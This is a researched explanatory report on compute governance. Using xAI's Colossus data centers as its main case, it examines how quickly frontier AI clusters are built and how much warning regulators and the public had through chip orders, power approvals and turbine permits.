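# What the rapid construction of frontier AI clusters means for oversight based on computing power

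## What does it mean to oversee AI through computing power?

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run AI systems. Governments already do this in several ways, such as restricting exports of AI chips and requiring developers of very large models to notify a regulator. Researchers have proposed going much further, up to international agreements under which inspectors would account for every advanced AI chip. Most of these ideas assume that an authority will learn of a large computing facility, or of a model in training, early enough to act.

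That assumption became harder to sustain in 2024, when the company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built Colossus by equipping a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 AI chips. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the work took 122 days, though others had told the company to expect 24 months.

### Why large models need so many chips

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large sets of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers little by little while the model processes data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates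 that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that much arithmetic.

Specialised chips help, but one is far too slow on its own. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak speed, so a single H100 would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand of them would need two months at that speed, but real training runs fall well short of it. At 30% of peak speed, the figure used in a worked example in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, training would take a little over six months.

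A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together and link them with fast connections. Because different clusters contain different chips, analysts measure their size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed.

Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers keep needing bigger clusters because better chips explain only part of that growth. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer training and 27% from faster chips.

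### The case for compute as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for overseeing AI through computing power. The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it at almost no cost. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects, and this gives a regulator several ways to oversee AI development.

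A large cluster is detectable because it fills an industrial building, draws as much electricity as a town and usually needs permits. Compute is also easy to count, since chips come in whole numbers and have known speeds. Whoever holds a chip can withhold compute by cutting off a user, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Very few firms supply compute. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and three companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need.

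Sastry and colleagues think that regulators should oversee how people use finished models, but that this would not be enough for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so a stolen or openly released copy is very hard to find. Some dangers could also arise inside the developer's company before any release. Training a dangerous model would still require a large, conspicuous computing cluster. An authority that learns of the cluster only after training has ended loses most of the advantage of overseeing AI through compute.

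Oversight based on compute has real weaknesses, many of which its proponents concede. Compute is a crude proxy for risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and would choose safeguards using more direct tests. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and improvements made after the main training run can help as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold. Withholding chips is also harder than it sounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a wide range of uncertainty. These problems suggest that any fixed compute rule will weaken with age, but they don't point to a better input to watch, since data and algorithms are harder to count and much harder to withhold.

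### FLOP, FLOP/s and the two kinds of threshold

FLOP/s and FLOP are often confused. FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip or cluster performs per second, and FLOP is the total number it has performed, much like a car's speed and the distance it has covered. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). The total depends on running time as well as speed, so a slow chip can reach any total if it runs long enough, and a very fast cluster that has never been switched on has a total of zero.

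Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. The original training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days.

Rules based on computing power can set a threshold for training or for clusters. A training threshold is a total number of FLOP above which a model or its developer falls under a rule; the European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵. A cluster threshold is a peak speed, chip count or power capacity above which the operator must report a facility, such as the 10²⁰ operations per second in the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110. A cluster threshold applies to anyone who possesses the machine, whatever they do with it, while a training threshold applies to a particular use, even by a developer who rents every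 chip.

Proposals differ widely in the thresholds they set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. Those four would prohibit training at totals ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. One of them would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

The two thresholds also give notice at different times. An operator knows the planned speed of a cluster long before the chips arrive. A developer can estimate the total computation for a training run before starting it, as Heim and Koessler point out, so a training threshold can in principle also give advance notice. But that notice has to come from the developer, because nothing visible from outside the building changes when a run passes a given number of FLOP.

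### From the decision to the released model

The steps after deciding to build a cluster are financing, ordering chips, securing a site and power, installing the hardware, and training and releasing a model. These steps overlap, and different people learn something at each.

Investors and lenders are the first to learn of a planned cluster. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate, but an authority that could see such financing would learn only that a company plans to spend heavily on computing. Chip orders are more specific. Buying tens of thousands of chips generally takes tens of weeks, and the seller knows the buyer and the quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, though,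 because large companies have many sites.

Local officials may learn of a data center site from a land deal or a building permit. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that putting up the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, which makes an empty factory very useful to a builder in a hurry. Getting power can take longer than everything else, with a national average wait of four years, according to Lovely. During that wait, a utility may know roughly how much electricity somebody wants and where. A builder can avoid the queue by generating power on site, for example with gas turbines, but the utility then loses that early knowledge, at least for a while.

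Installation is the most visible step. Workers install cooling equipment outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. The workforce is also hard to overlook. About 3,000 people were on site at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025.

Once training starts, outward signs are no longer informative, because a cluster training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the compute in a finished data center. The developer knows, and if it rents the cluster, the cloud company may know too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into checking the uses that operators declare and making sure there are no others. It focuses on large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips for several months.

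Sastry and colleagues write that before the executive order of October 2023, the US government typically found out about a new advanced model when everyone else did, at its release.

Developers planning smaller training runs can skip most of the sequence. Epoch AI estimates that they can spend up to roughly $30 million on rented chips with almost no delay, which is enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Overseers then have no construction to watch, so any early notice has to come from the developer or the company that rents out the chips.

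### Build time, lead time and warning time

People who call a cluster "fast" may be referring to any of three periods: build time, lead time or warning time. Build time runs from the start of work on a site to the first operation of its chips. Lead time runs from the decision to build until the cluster can be used, so it includes the orders for chips and power. (Epoch AI uses the term for a longer span, up to the deployment of the finished model, which it estimates at about half a year when a developer buys chips and one to two years when the developer needs a new data center.) Warning time, the one that matters for oversight, runs from the moment an authority learns of a cluster or training run to the event it wants to be able to act on.

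A hypothetical project shows how loosely the three are connected. A company decides to build a cluster and orders its chips in month 0. Site work starts in month 6, and the chips first run in month 10. Training begins in month 11, and the company releases the model in month 17. Build time is four months, measured from the start of site work to the chips' first run, while lead time is ten months because it starts with the decision to build.

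| The authority first learns of the project from | Month | Warning before training starts | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chip order | 0 | 11 months | 17 months |
| the start of work on the site | 6 | 5 months | 11 months |
| the first operation of the chips | 10 | 1 month | 7 months |
| the release | 17 | none | none |

The build time is four months in every row. If construction had taken 24 months instead, and every later step had moved back by 20 months, an authority that watches building sites would have had 25 months of warning before training. With the four-month build, it has five. An authority that learns of the cluster only once the chips are running gets one month in either case, so fast construction does not reduce its warning.

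### Two views of what Colossus implies

If a private firm can build frontier-scale compute in months, which forms of oversight still give overseers timely notice? There are two natural starting points, and both have merit.

On the first view, fast building undermines oversight because officials need just as long to receive a notice, understand it and decide what to do, however quickly a site goes up. The sites also keep growing. According to Epoch AI, the record size has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. Some researchers doubt that searching for buildings is reliable, for reasons that have little to do with speed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that secret data centers may be hard to detect, and that distributed training, in which developers train one model on chips at several separate sites, lets many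 data centers work as one. They prefer to track the chips. However, they are considering a government determined to cheat, which is a much harder case than a company that advertises its cluster.

On the second view, a huge industrial site is hard to hide, however fast it is built. Epoch AI finds the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project somewhat inapt because rows of cooling equipment and thousands of workers make these sites hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the size of Colossus's first stage. They add that this threshold comes from a single open study and that they cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site ten times as large.

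The second view seems much more convincing on whether outsiders can find such a site than on when they would. In November 2025, more than a year after Colossus began operating, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described the true capacity and progress of the large sites as having been opaque until then, even though all of them would have been visible in satellite images. Outsiders need to know where to look, and Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media before it turns to satellite images and permits. The first clue may therefore come when the builder chooses to give it, and a four-month build leaves little time to follow it up.

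## What did outsiders know while Colossus was being built?

On 2 September 2024, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, posted that Colossus had come online that weekend with 100,000 H100 chips, 122 days after work began (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). That puts the start around 3 May, which fits xAI's own timeline. The public first heard of the project on 5 June, more than a quarter of the way through the 122 days.

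| Date | What xAI did | What the public or an authority knew |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Began planning with Memphis officials | The officials in the talks knew, but the public did not |
| Early May | Started work | Still no public announcement |
| 5 June | Had been at work for about a month | The chamber of commerce announced the project and withheld the address |
| June | Brought in the first gas turbines | The health department told residents it had no permit on record |
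| 9 July | Was asking for 150 megawatts of grid power | The city's utility briefed a council committee |
| July | Ran the first chips | Musk said publicly that training had begun |
| 1 August | Had no air permit for its turbines | The health department reported no permit applications and no meeting notes |
| 26 August | Had at least 18 turbines on site | Environmental groups sent the health department their count |
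| 2 September | Had 100,000 chips online, according to Musk | The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, was still reviewing the power request |
| 7 November | Was running the cluster partly on turbines | The TVA's board approved 150 megawatts |
| 4 December | Was expanding the cluster | xAI announced plans for more than a million chips |
| February 2025 | Reached 200,000 chips | Musk had announced the doubling in September |

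### What the 122 days leave out

xAI spent the 122 days converting a building that already had much of what a data center needs. According to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024), the former Electrolux factory has 785,000 square feet of floor and came with full air conditioning, a cooling tower and heavy power feeds. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, already had large water and gas mains in the road and a substation next door, according to its *2025 xAI Update* (2025). A new shell alone usually takes well over a year to build, so the choice of building may have saved more time than anything xAI did inside it.

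The count also leaves out the time it took to get the chips. Hetzner reports that xAI gave itself a head start by taking AI chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. An authority watching for new orders from xAI would have missed these chips.

Quartz reported that at the June announcement, the head of the chamber of commerce said Musk and xAI had been working with Memphis officials since March. The lead time from the start of planning was therefore at least four months to the first chips and about six months to the full 100,000.

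In one respect, though, 122 days is too long. Tom's Hardware dates the launch of Colossus to July 2024, which makes the build time only two to three months. Nvidia has said that training started only 19 days after the first rack (a cabinet of servers) arrived. If training did begin in July, the first rack arrived between 12 June and 12 July, and the building probably held no AI chips for at least the first 40 days.

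Musk said in July that xAI was already training on 100,000 chips, but the site's power supply makes this doubtful. In early July, the site had 8 megawatts from the grid and an unknown number of turbines, while MLGW put the full cluster's peak demand at 150 megawatts. xAI more likely started with part of the cluster and added the rest over the summer.

xAI says the expansion to 200,000 chips took another 92 days, and the whole period from groundbreaking to February 2025 took 276. The two phases add up to only 214 days, so about two months fall outside both. Outsiders had better notice of the doubling than of the original cluster, because Musk mentioned it in his September post, five months ahead. In December, Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Memphis Announces Expansion Of Supercomputer with Addition Of Tech Companies* (2024) added a target of a million chips.

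### Who knew about the site, and when

Some officials knew about the project well before 5 June. Michigan Public lists the mayor, the chamber of commerce and utility representatives, and reports that the MLGW officials who knew had signed nondisclosure agreements. MLGW's president, Doug McGowen, took part in an early pitch to Musk, who apparently cut it short because he wanted to hear about power.

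City council members found out the night before the announcement or on the day. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whose district includes the factory, learned of it from the evening news. MLGW's board was no better informed, according to Memphis Community Against Pollution's *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (2024), a letter that local groups sent to the TVA's board on 29 July. At a 17 July meeting, one of MLGW's commissioners had still not heard that the TVA needed to approve anything.

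Outsiders learned a good deal from the announcement. Greater Memphis Chamber's *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024) described the world's largest supercomputer, to be housed in a former manufacturing facility, and thanked the building's owner by name. The chamber withheld the address at xAI's request, citing "global security concerns", according to 3B Media News' *MUSK'S XAI TO BUILD WORLDS LARGEST SUPERCOMPUTER FACILITY IN MEMPHIS*. The address doesn't seem to have stayed secret for long, since *Elon Musk-founded xAI to build 'gigafactory of compute' in Memphis* (Hardiman, 2024), published online the same day, listed Electrolux among its topics.

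Outsiders had more trouble learning when the facility would open than where it was. The chamber expected it to open before the end of the year, but the first chips were running within two months. By mid-July the local press had a closer estimate of mid-August, which was still later than the actual start.

MLGW filled in the details in July. It told a council committee on 9 July that the site had 8 megawatts, would soon have 50, and wanted 150, for which somebody would have to build a $24 million substation. WREG, a local television station, reported that the 50 megawatts would be ready by 1 August. Two weeks after the briefing, in MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, the utility described xAI as already operating in the factory and listed the electricity, water and gas agreements it had signed. It also pointed out that it could not by law refuse service that a customer could reasonably demand.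 So the public body that knew most about the project had little freedom to say no. (NPR, which produced Michigan Public's story, asked for the contracts and got a refusal because it was not a citizen of Tennessee.)

Applying for tax breaks might have brought the project before the public sooner, because an application would probably have put it on a public agenda. The chamber had named the local economic development agency among the bodies that still had to approve the project. xAI then chose to forgo incentives and pay its property taxes in full, according to the mayor.

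### Power before the grid connection

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplies electricity to Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), and the TVA's board must approve any load above 100 megawatts, according to Memphis Flyer. In principle, this was the strongest check on Colossus, because the full cluster needed 150 megawatts.

xAI avoided the wait by starting small on the grid and making up the difference itself. MLGW could provide the first 50 megawatts without a vote of the TVA's board. For the rest xAI installed gas turbines, with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts by late August.

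The TVA knew of the request by 5 June, and in September it was still waiting for more information from the company. Its board approved the 150 megawatts on 7 November, about two months after Musk had announced completion and more than three months after the first chips ran. According to West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer*, the supercomputer was already online and using temporary turbines.

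The physical connection took longer still. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the temporary generators were running while MLGW worked on the new substation for the first 150 megawatts. MLGW was delivering all 150 megawatts by 5 May (MLGW, 2025), but the cluster had already doubled by then.

A refusal by the TVA in November probably would not have stopped the training. The turbines and the 50 megawatts from MLGW added up to roughly the power xAI had asked for. As long as the turbines could run, the TVA was deciding where xAI would get its electricity and had little say over whether the chips would operate.

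### The turbines and the missing permits

That left the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis. The first turbines appeared in June. The NAACP (2025), a civil rights organisation, later wrote that when residents asked about a permit that month, the department had none on record, although xAI was already operating 18 turbines. xAI may not have had 18 until later in the summer, since Michigan Public reports that the number of turbines grew over the following months.

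In the June press release, the county mayor credited the health department with a significant role in bringing xAI to Memphis. Lawyers for local groups then requested the department's records. On 1 August the department replied that it had no construction or operating permit applications for the address and no meeting notes about the project. Nine days later, Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) brought the missing permits to wider attention.

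Memphis Community Against Pollution's letter of 26 August 2024, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, reported at least 18 turbines. The groups had counted them on commercial satellite images and identified the four largest from the property line.

The legal dispute was over an exemption for "nonroad engines", which can include portable generators that stay at a site for less than a year. The groups argued that the exemption does not cover engines that fall under federal emission standards for new sources. Those standards apply to turbines, even portable ones, that burn more than 10 million British thermal units (a measure of heat) of fuel per hour. Each of the four largest turbines at Colossus burned about 155 million. The health department held that it could regulate only generators that stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency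 was responsible for the rest. That agency told NPR it had issued no permits and was "looking into the matter".

xAI kept to the view that temporary turbines needed no permit, and the health department ended up agreeing, according to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*. The company did apply for a permit for 15 turbines to run for longer. On 31 March 2025 a photographer on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the local groups, recorded 35 at the site. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes what followed. After complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by October only 12 were visible. (FAS also writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 turbines in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with what the health department was saying that August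 and September.)

*Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (SELC, 2025) reports that the department granted the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. This was about a year after the first turbines started up. Whoever was right about the law, a permit granted that late gives outsiders no advance notice.

### Colossus 2 and the move to Mississippi

xAI's second large site, Colossus 2, occupies another existing building, on Tulane Road in Memphis, close to the Mississippi state line. Here the local utility had much less to tell. In May 2025 MLGW was still waiting for a final power request, without which it would not begin a study of the effects on the grid. On 22 July MLGW (2025) stated that it supplied about half a megawatt to the address and was not powering Colossus 2. It referred further questions to xAI.

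The data center's power came from across the state line. On 1 August 2025, the mayor of Southaven, Mississippi, wrote that xAI had bought a former power plant about a mile from the data center, according to the Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025). An xAI manager had told the Memphis Rotary Club that at the second site "we are copying and pasting what we did" at the first.

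The copy at Southaven was much bigger than the original. Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that Mississippi let portable turbines run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at Southaven, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, and the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 megawatts. The plant's location was well known by then, but regulators still had an outdated idea of its size, which suggests that a single notification at the start of a project would not be enough.

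The company's next building in Southaven received more publicity, as xAI sought tax incentives from Mississippi. State officials announced the project in January 2026, and Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* gives February as the expected start of operations. If that schedule held, the public had about a month's notice.

On 20 August 2026 the TVA's board approved a supply of more than 100 megawatts for Colossus 2, which had run off-grid until then, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). On 29 November Musk posted that workers were connecting the site to the TVA's high-voltage network, for almost a gigawatt of additional power. Voltgrid News found no TVA statement confirming the amount or giving a date. Two days after Musk's post, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was live. The connection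 date therefore rests on a local news report, and Musk is the only known source for the figure of almost a gigawatt.

Even so, the order of events is clear. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI's Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* concerned turbines already powering Colossus 2, and the NAACP filed its suit in April 2026. The TVA's approval in August came at least three and a half months after the first chips ran, and the grid connection, if it went live around 1 December, came at least seven months after they did.

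### What the authorities were asking

From 5 June 2024, roughly four to eight weeks before training began, anyone who followed the Memphis news could know that xAI was building an enormous AI cluster there. Officials who joined the talks in March had about four months' notice. That is enough time to question a company, but probably not to write and enforce a rule.

The speed of construction explains only some of the late approvals. If the project had taken two years, the TVA's board could have voted long before the first chips ran, but the health department would still have believed it had no authority over temporary turbines. The department knew or could have known about the turbines from the first summer, and residents and lawyers kept reminding it.

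None of these bodies was trying to oversee AI. MLGW studied whether its other customers would run short of water, gas or electricity. The TVA looked at the grid, and the health department looked at how long the turbines would stay. When the federal government took an interest in what Colossus 2 was training, it sought to protect the work. In June 2026 the Justice Department moved to intervene in the NAACP's suit to oppose it, arguing that shutting down the site's power would threaten AI innovation and national security.

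In 2024, anyone could easily have found out what the first Colossus was for. Musk said in a July interview that he hoped to release Grok 3, the model the cluster was to train, by December, and that it should then be the most powerful AI in the world. Executive Order 14110, then in force, called for reports to the federal government on clusters of about this size, but it depended on the company to make them. The public learned what Colossus would train because Musk wanted to advertise it. A developer that preferred to keep quiet could have completed all of these local procedures without mentioning a model.

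## Is that speed typical of frontier clusters?

xAI had its first chips running in Memphis within four months of starting work. At the two largest AI data centers that other companies have built, the same step took about 16 months. These figures come from Epoch AI's database, the best public record of how long such projects take. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a summary page updated on 23 November 2026, says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

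### How Epoch AI dates a build

Epoch AI looks for three milestones at each site: the start of construction, first operation and one gigawatt. Construction starts with the first land clearing or building work seen in satellite images or local permits. First operation is the earliest sign that the site is drawing power for its computers. A site reaches the last milestone when its total power capacity, including cooling and other overheads, passes one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), even if the campus is far from finished.

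Satellite images don't show racks being installed inside a building, so Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. The original Colossus was built from start to finish in less than 150 days. Where Epoch AI has no other evidence, it would therefore overestimate how long a builder as fast as xAI took.

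The default can also be too short. At the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, one building had its roof by 10 May 2025, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts it as operational only from 23 December, seven and a half months later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a similar gap in Texas. Two newer buildings looked complete from above on 24 March 2026, but a month later Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 megawatts were operating at the site, about the capacity of the two older buildings alone. Epoch AI now counts the newer two as operational from 23 May.

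Other errors are harder to estimate. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, but clouds can hide the site, and high-resolution images are sporadic. Also, some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when the cluster is online.

The database can also lag behind the builders' own figures. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives the company's figure of 1.7 gigawatts for 30 September. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, for a total of about 1.3 gigawatts with Colossus 1. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which closes most of the gap, though SpaceX may not be measuring the same thing.

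The database is also not a random sample. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of its 99 sites are in the United States. A list of completed first phases also over-represents fast projects, because unfinished ones have no build time yet. For example, land clearing for a second Texas site for OpenAI began in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still showed no capacity there in July 2026.

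### Four sites on the same clock

The table compares the two Colossus sites with their two largest competitors. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. The dates for reaching a gigawatt are based on IT power plus Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Start of construction | First operation | Time to first operation | Time to one gigawatt | Latest IT power |
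|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 24 April 2024 | 11 August 2024 (35 MW) | 3.6 months | Not planned | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 (239 MW) | 7.7 months | 15.5 months (June 2026) | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 (398 MW) | 16.4 months | 25 months (March 2026) | 1,037 MW |
| Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 (103 MW) | 15.9 months | 29 months (November 2026) | 824 MW |

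Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* counts from when a new road appeared on the site, nine days before the start that Musk's count implies. By that measure, the site reached 100,000 chips after 131 days instead of 122, a difference too small to matter here.

The choice of start date matters much more for Colossus 2. According to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, SpaceX told investors that it brought the site's first cluster online in 91 days, faster than the original Colossus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 233 days from the first land clearing to the same cluster coming online. Counting back 91 days from the date Epoch AI gives for the cluster coming online leads to 20 July 2025, and Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report that a Musk post showed some racks already in place that month. SpaceX is therefore probably counting from around when the racks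 arrived, which leaves out nearly five months of site work.

Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI took six months to reach about 200 megawatts of cooling at its site, compared with 15 months at Abilene. By Epoch AI's dates for first operation, xAI took eight months and Abilene took 16, so xAI was about twice as fast, and its first phase was larger.

Colossus 2 took longer to grow than many people expected. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* said the site could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 megawatts. Musk announced in January 2026 that it had reached a gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's satellite image showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. The site passed a gigawatt in June, about eight months after its first cluster.

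GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range for Epoch AI's sites, from just over a year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation. The lower end is close to the 12 months that Epoch AI then projected for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt, so the range probably measures the time to reach gigawatt capacity rather than to complete a first phase.

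Small sites are not reliably faster to build. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a construction time of 18 months for a 42-megawatt building in Norway. Microsoft had nearly finished clearing land for a San Antonio site in February 2022, but the site's first 19 megawatts were not operating until July 2024.

### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how lead times, which in its usage include training, grow with the amount a company invests in compute.

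| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

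As spending grows from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase. The lead time rises unevenly because each larger scale depends on a slower supplier. A cloud company can provide a thousand chips within days, but a new power plant takes much longer.

Epoch AI expects these delays to accumulate. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, so they will fund perhaps a tenfold one and see what it earns before funding the next. If each round takes longer, investors also wait longer to see those earnings. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 on the existing trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It thinks lead times could plausibly grow by as little as four months with each tenfold expansion, and it cites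 Colossus as evidence that builders can shorten them.

By late 2026 there was enough construction to check part of the forecast of two to three years. New Carlisle had about $34.5 billion of capacity after 25 months and Abilene had about $31.2 billion after 29, so both fit the forecast. They did slightly better than it, since it also covers planning and training. Colossus 2 had $35.8 billion of capacity in less than 16 months, well ahead of the forecast.

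The estimate of an extra year per tenfold increase in compute fits even xAI surprisingly well. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents after a little over four months, and Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million after 15.5 months, so eleven times the compute took about 11 months longer. This comparison uses only build times, from two sites owned by one company, so it can't settle whether the estimate is right. But it suggests that xAI builds much faster than its competitors at a given scale, and that its larger clusters still take longer.

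Forecasts for individual sites have been both too early and too late. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centers to reach a gigawatt during 2026. By late November three seem to have done so, though the date for Abilene depends on an estimate for its last two buildings. The next largest, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, were at about 810 and 760 megawatts with the usual overheads. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027, but the expected date is now the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI now projects that Meta's Hyperion will be completed in 2028, whereas its earlier article on lead times gave an arrival date of late 2029 or 2030.

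The largest site grew elevenfold in the 21 months to June 2026, with no sign of the predicted slowdown. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the prediction was mainly about a company's total compute, and companies build at many sites at once. However, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no site will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which growth will return to the earlier trend.

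### Which steps money can shorten

Reusing an existing building, as xAI did both times, can save time but doesn't guarantee speed. In July 2024, workers began fitting new cooling equipment to three existing buildings at Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China. According to the data in Globaia, the buildings were operating only by September 2025, almost 14 months later.

Temporary power has probably sped xAI up just as much. The company rented gas turbines for Colossus 2 from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, and Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that about 400 of the 600 megawatts in Solaris's fleet were serving xAI by September 2025. Rented turbines are already built, so using them avoids the wait for new ones, which may take years. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient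 kind that large gas power plants use.

At Abilene the developer, Crusoe, got around that queue by ordering turbines derived from jet engines. Texas approved its application for a 360-megawatt power plant in six days. But other builders had the same idea, and waits for these turbines grew quickly too, so the shortcut works best for the builders who use it early. It is also expensive. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview gives $9–11 billion per gigawatt for a typical powered building without chips.

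Money can also pay for parallel work. Crews worked around the clock on the first two buildings at Abilene, and Crusoe announced that they were operational 12 months after the crews began putting up the structures. Cleanview had not measured a faster project. (Epoch AI's figure of 16 months counts from the start of land clearing.) Crusoe didn't keep up that pace. The next two buildings, which it had planned to finish in March 2026, came online at least two months late. In the site's first winter, trouble with power and cooling equipment also took it offline for days at a time.

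Chip production is much harder to speed up. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, partly because lithography machines from ASML take 12 to 18 months to arrive. One buyer can move up the queue or take over another's chips, as xAI did with Tesla's, but then someone else has to wait longer. So a single cluster can go up in a few months even though the industry's total chip supply takes years to respond to demand.

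Connections to the grid are slow for similar reasons. Large sites need substations with heavy transformers, and these often come last. Microsoft's first building in San Antonio was complete before its substation, and Globaia's copy of the data gives this as the reason for the building's late start. At Colossus 1, the third substation looked finished in September 2025, but a satellite image showed it connected to the building only the following February, 22 months after work on the site began. According to Cleanview, getting a grid connection in Northern Virginia can take up to seven years, compared with two a few years ago.

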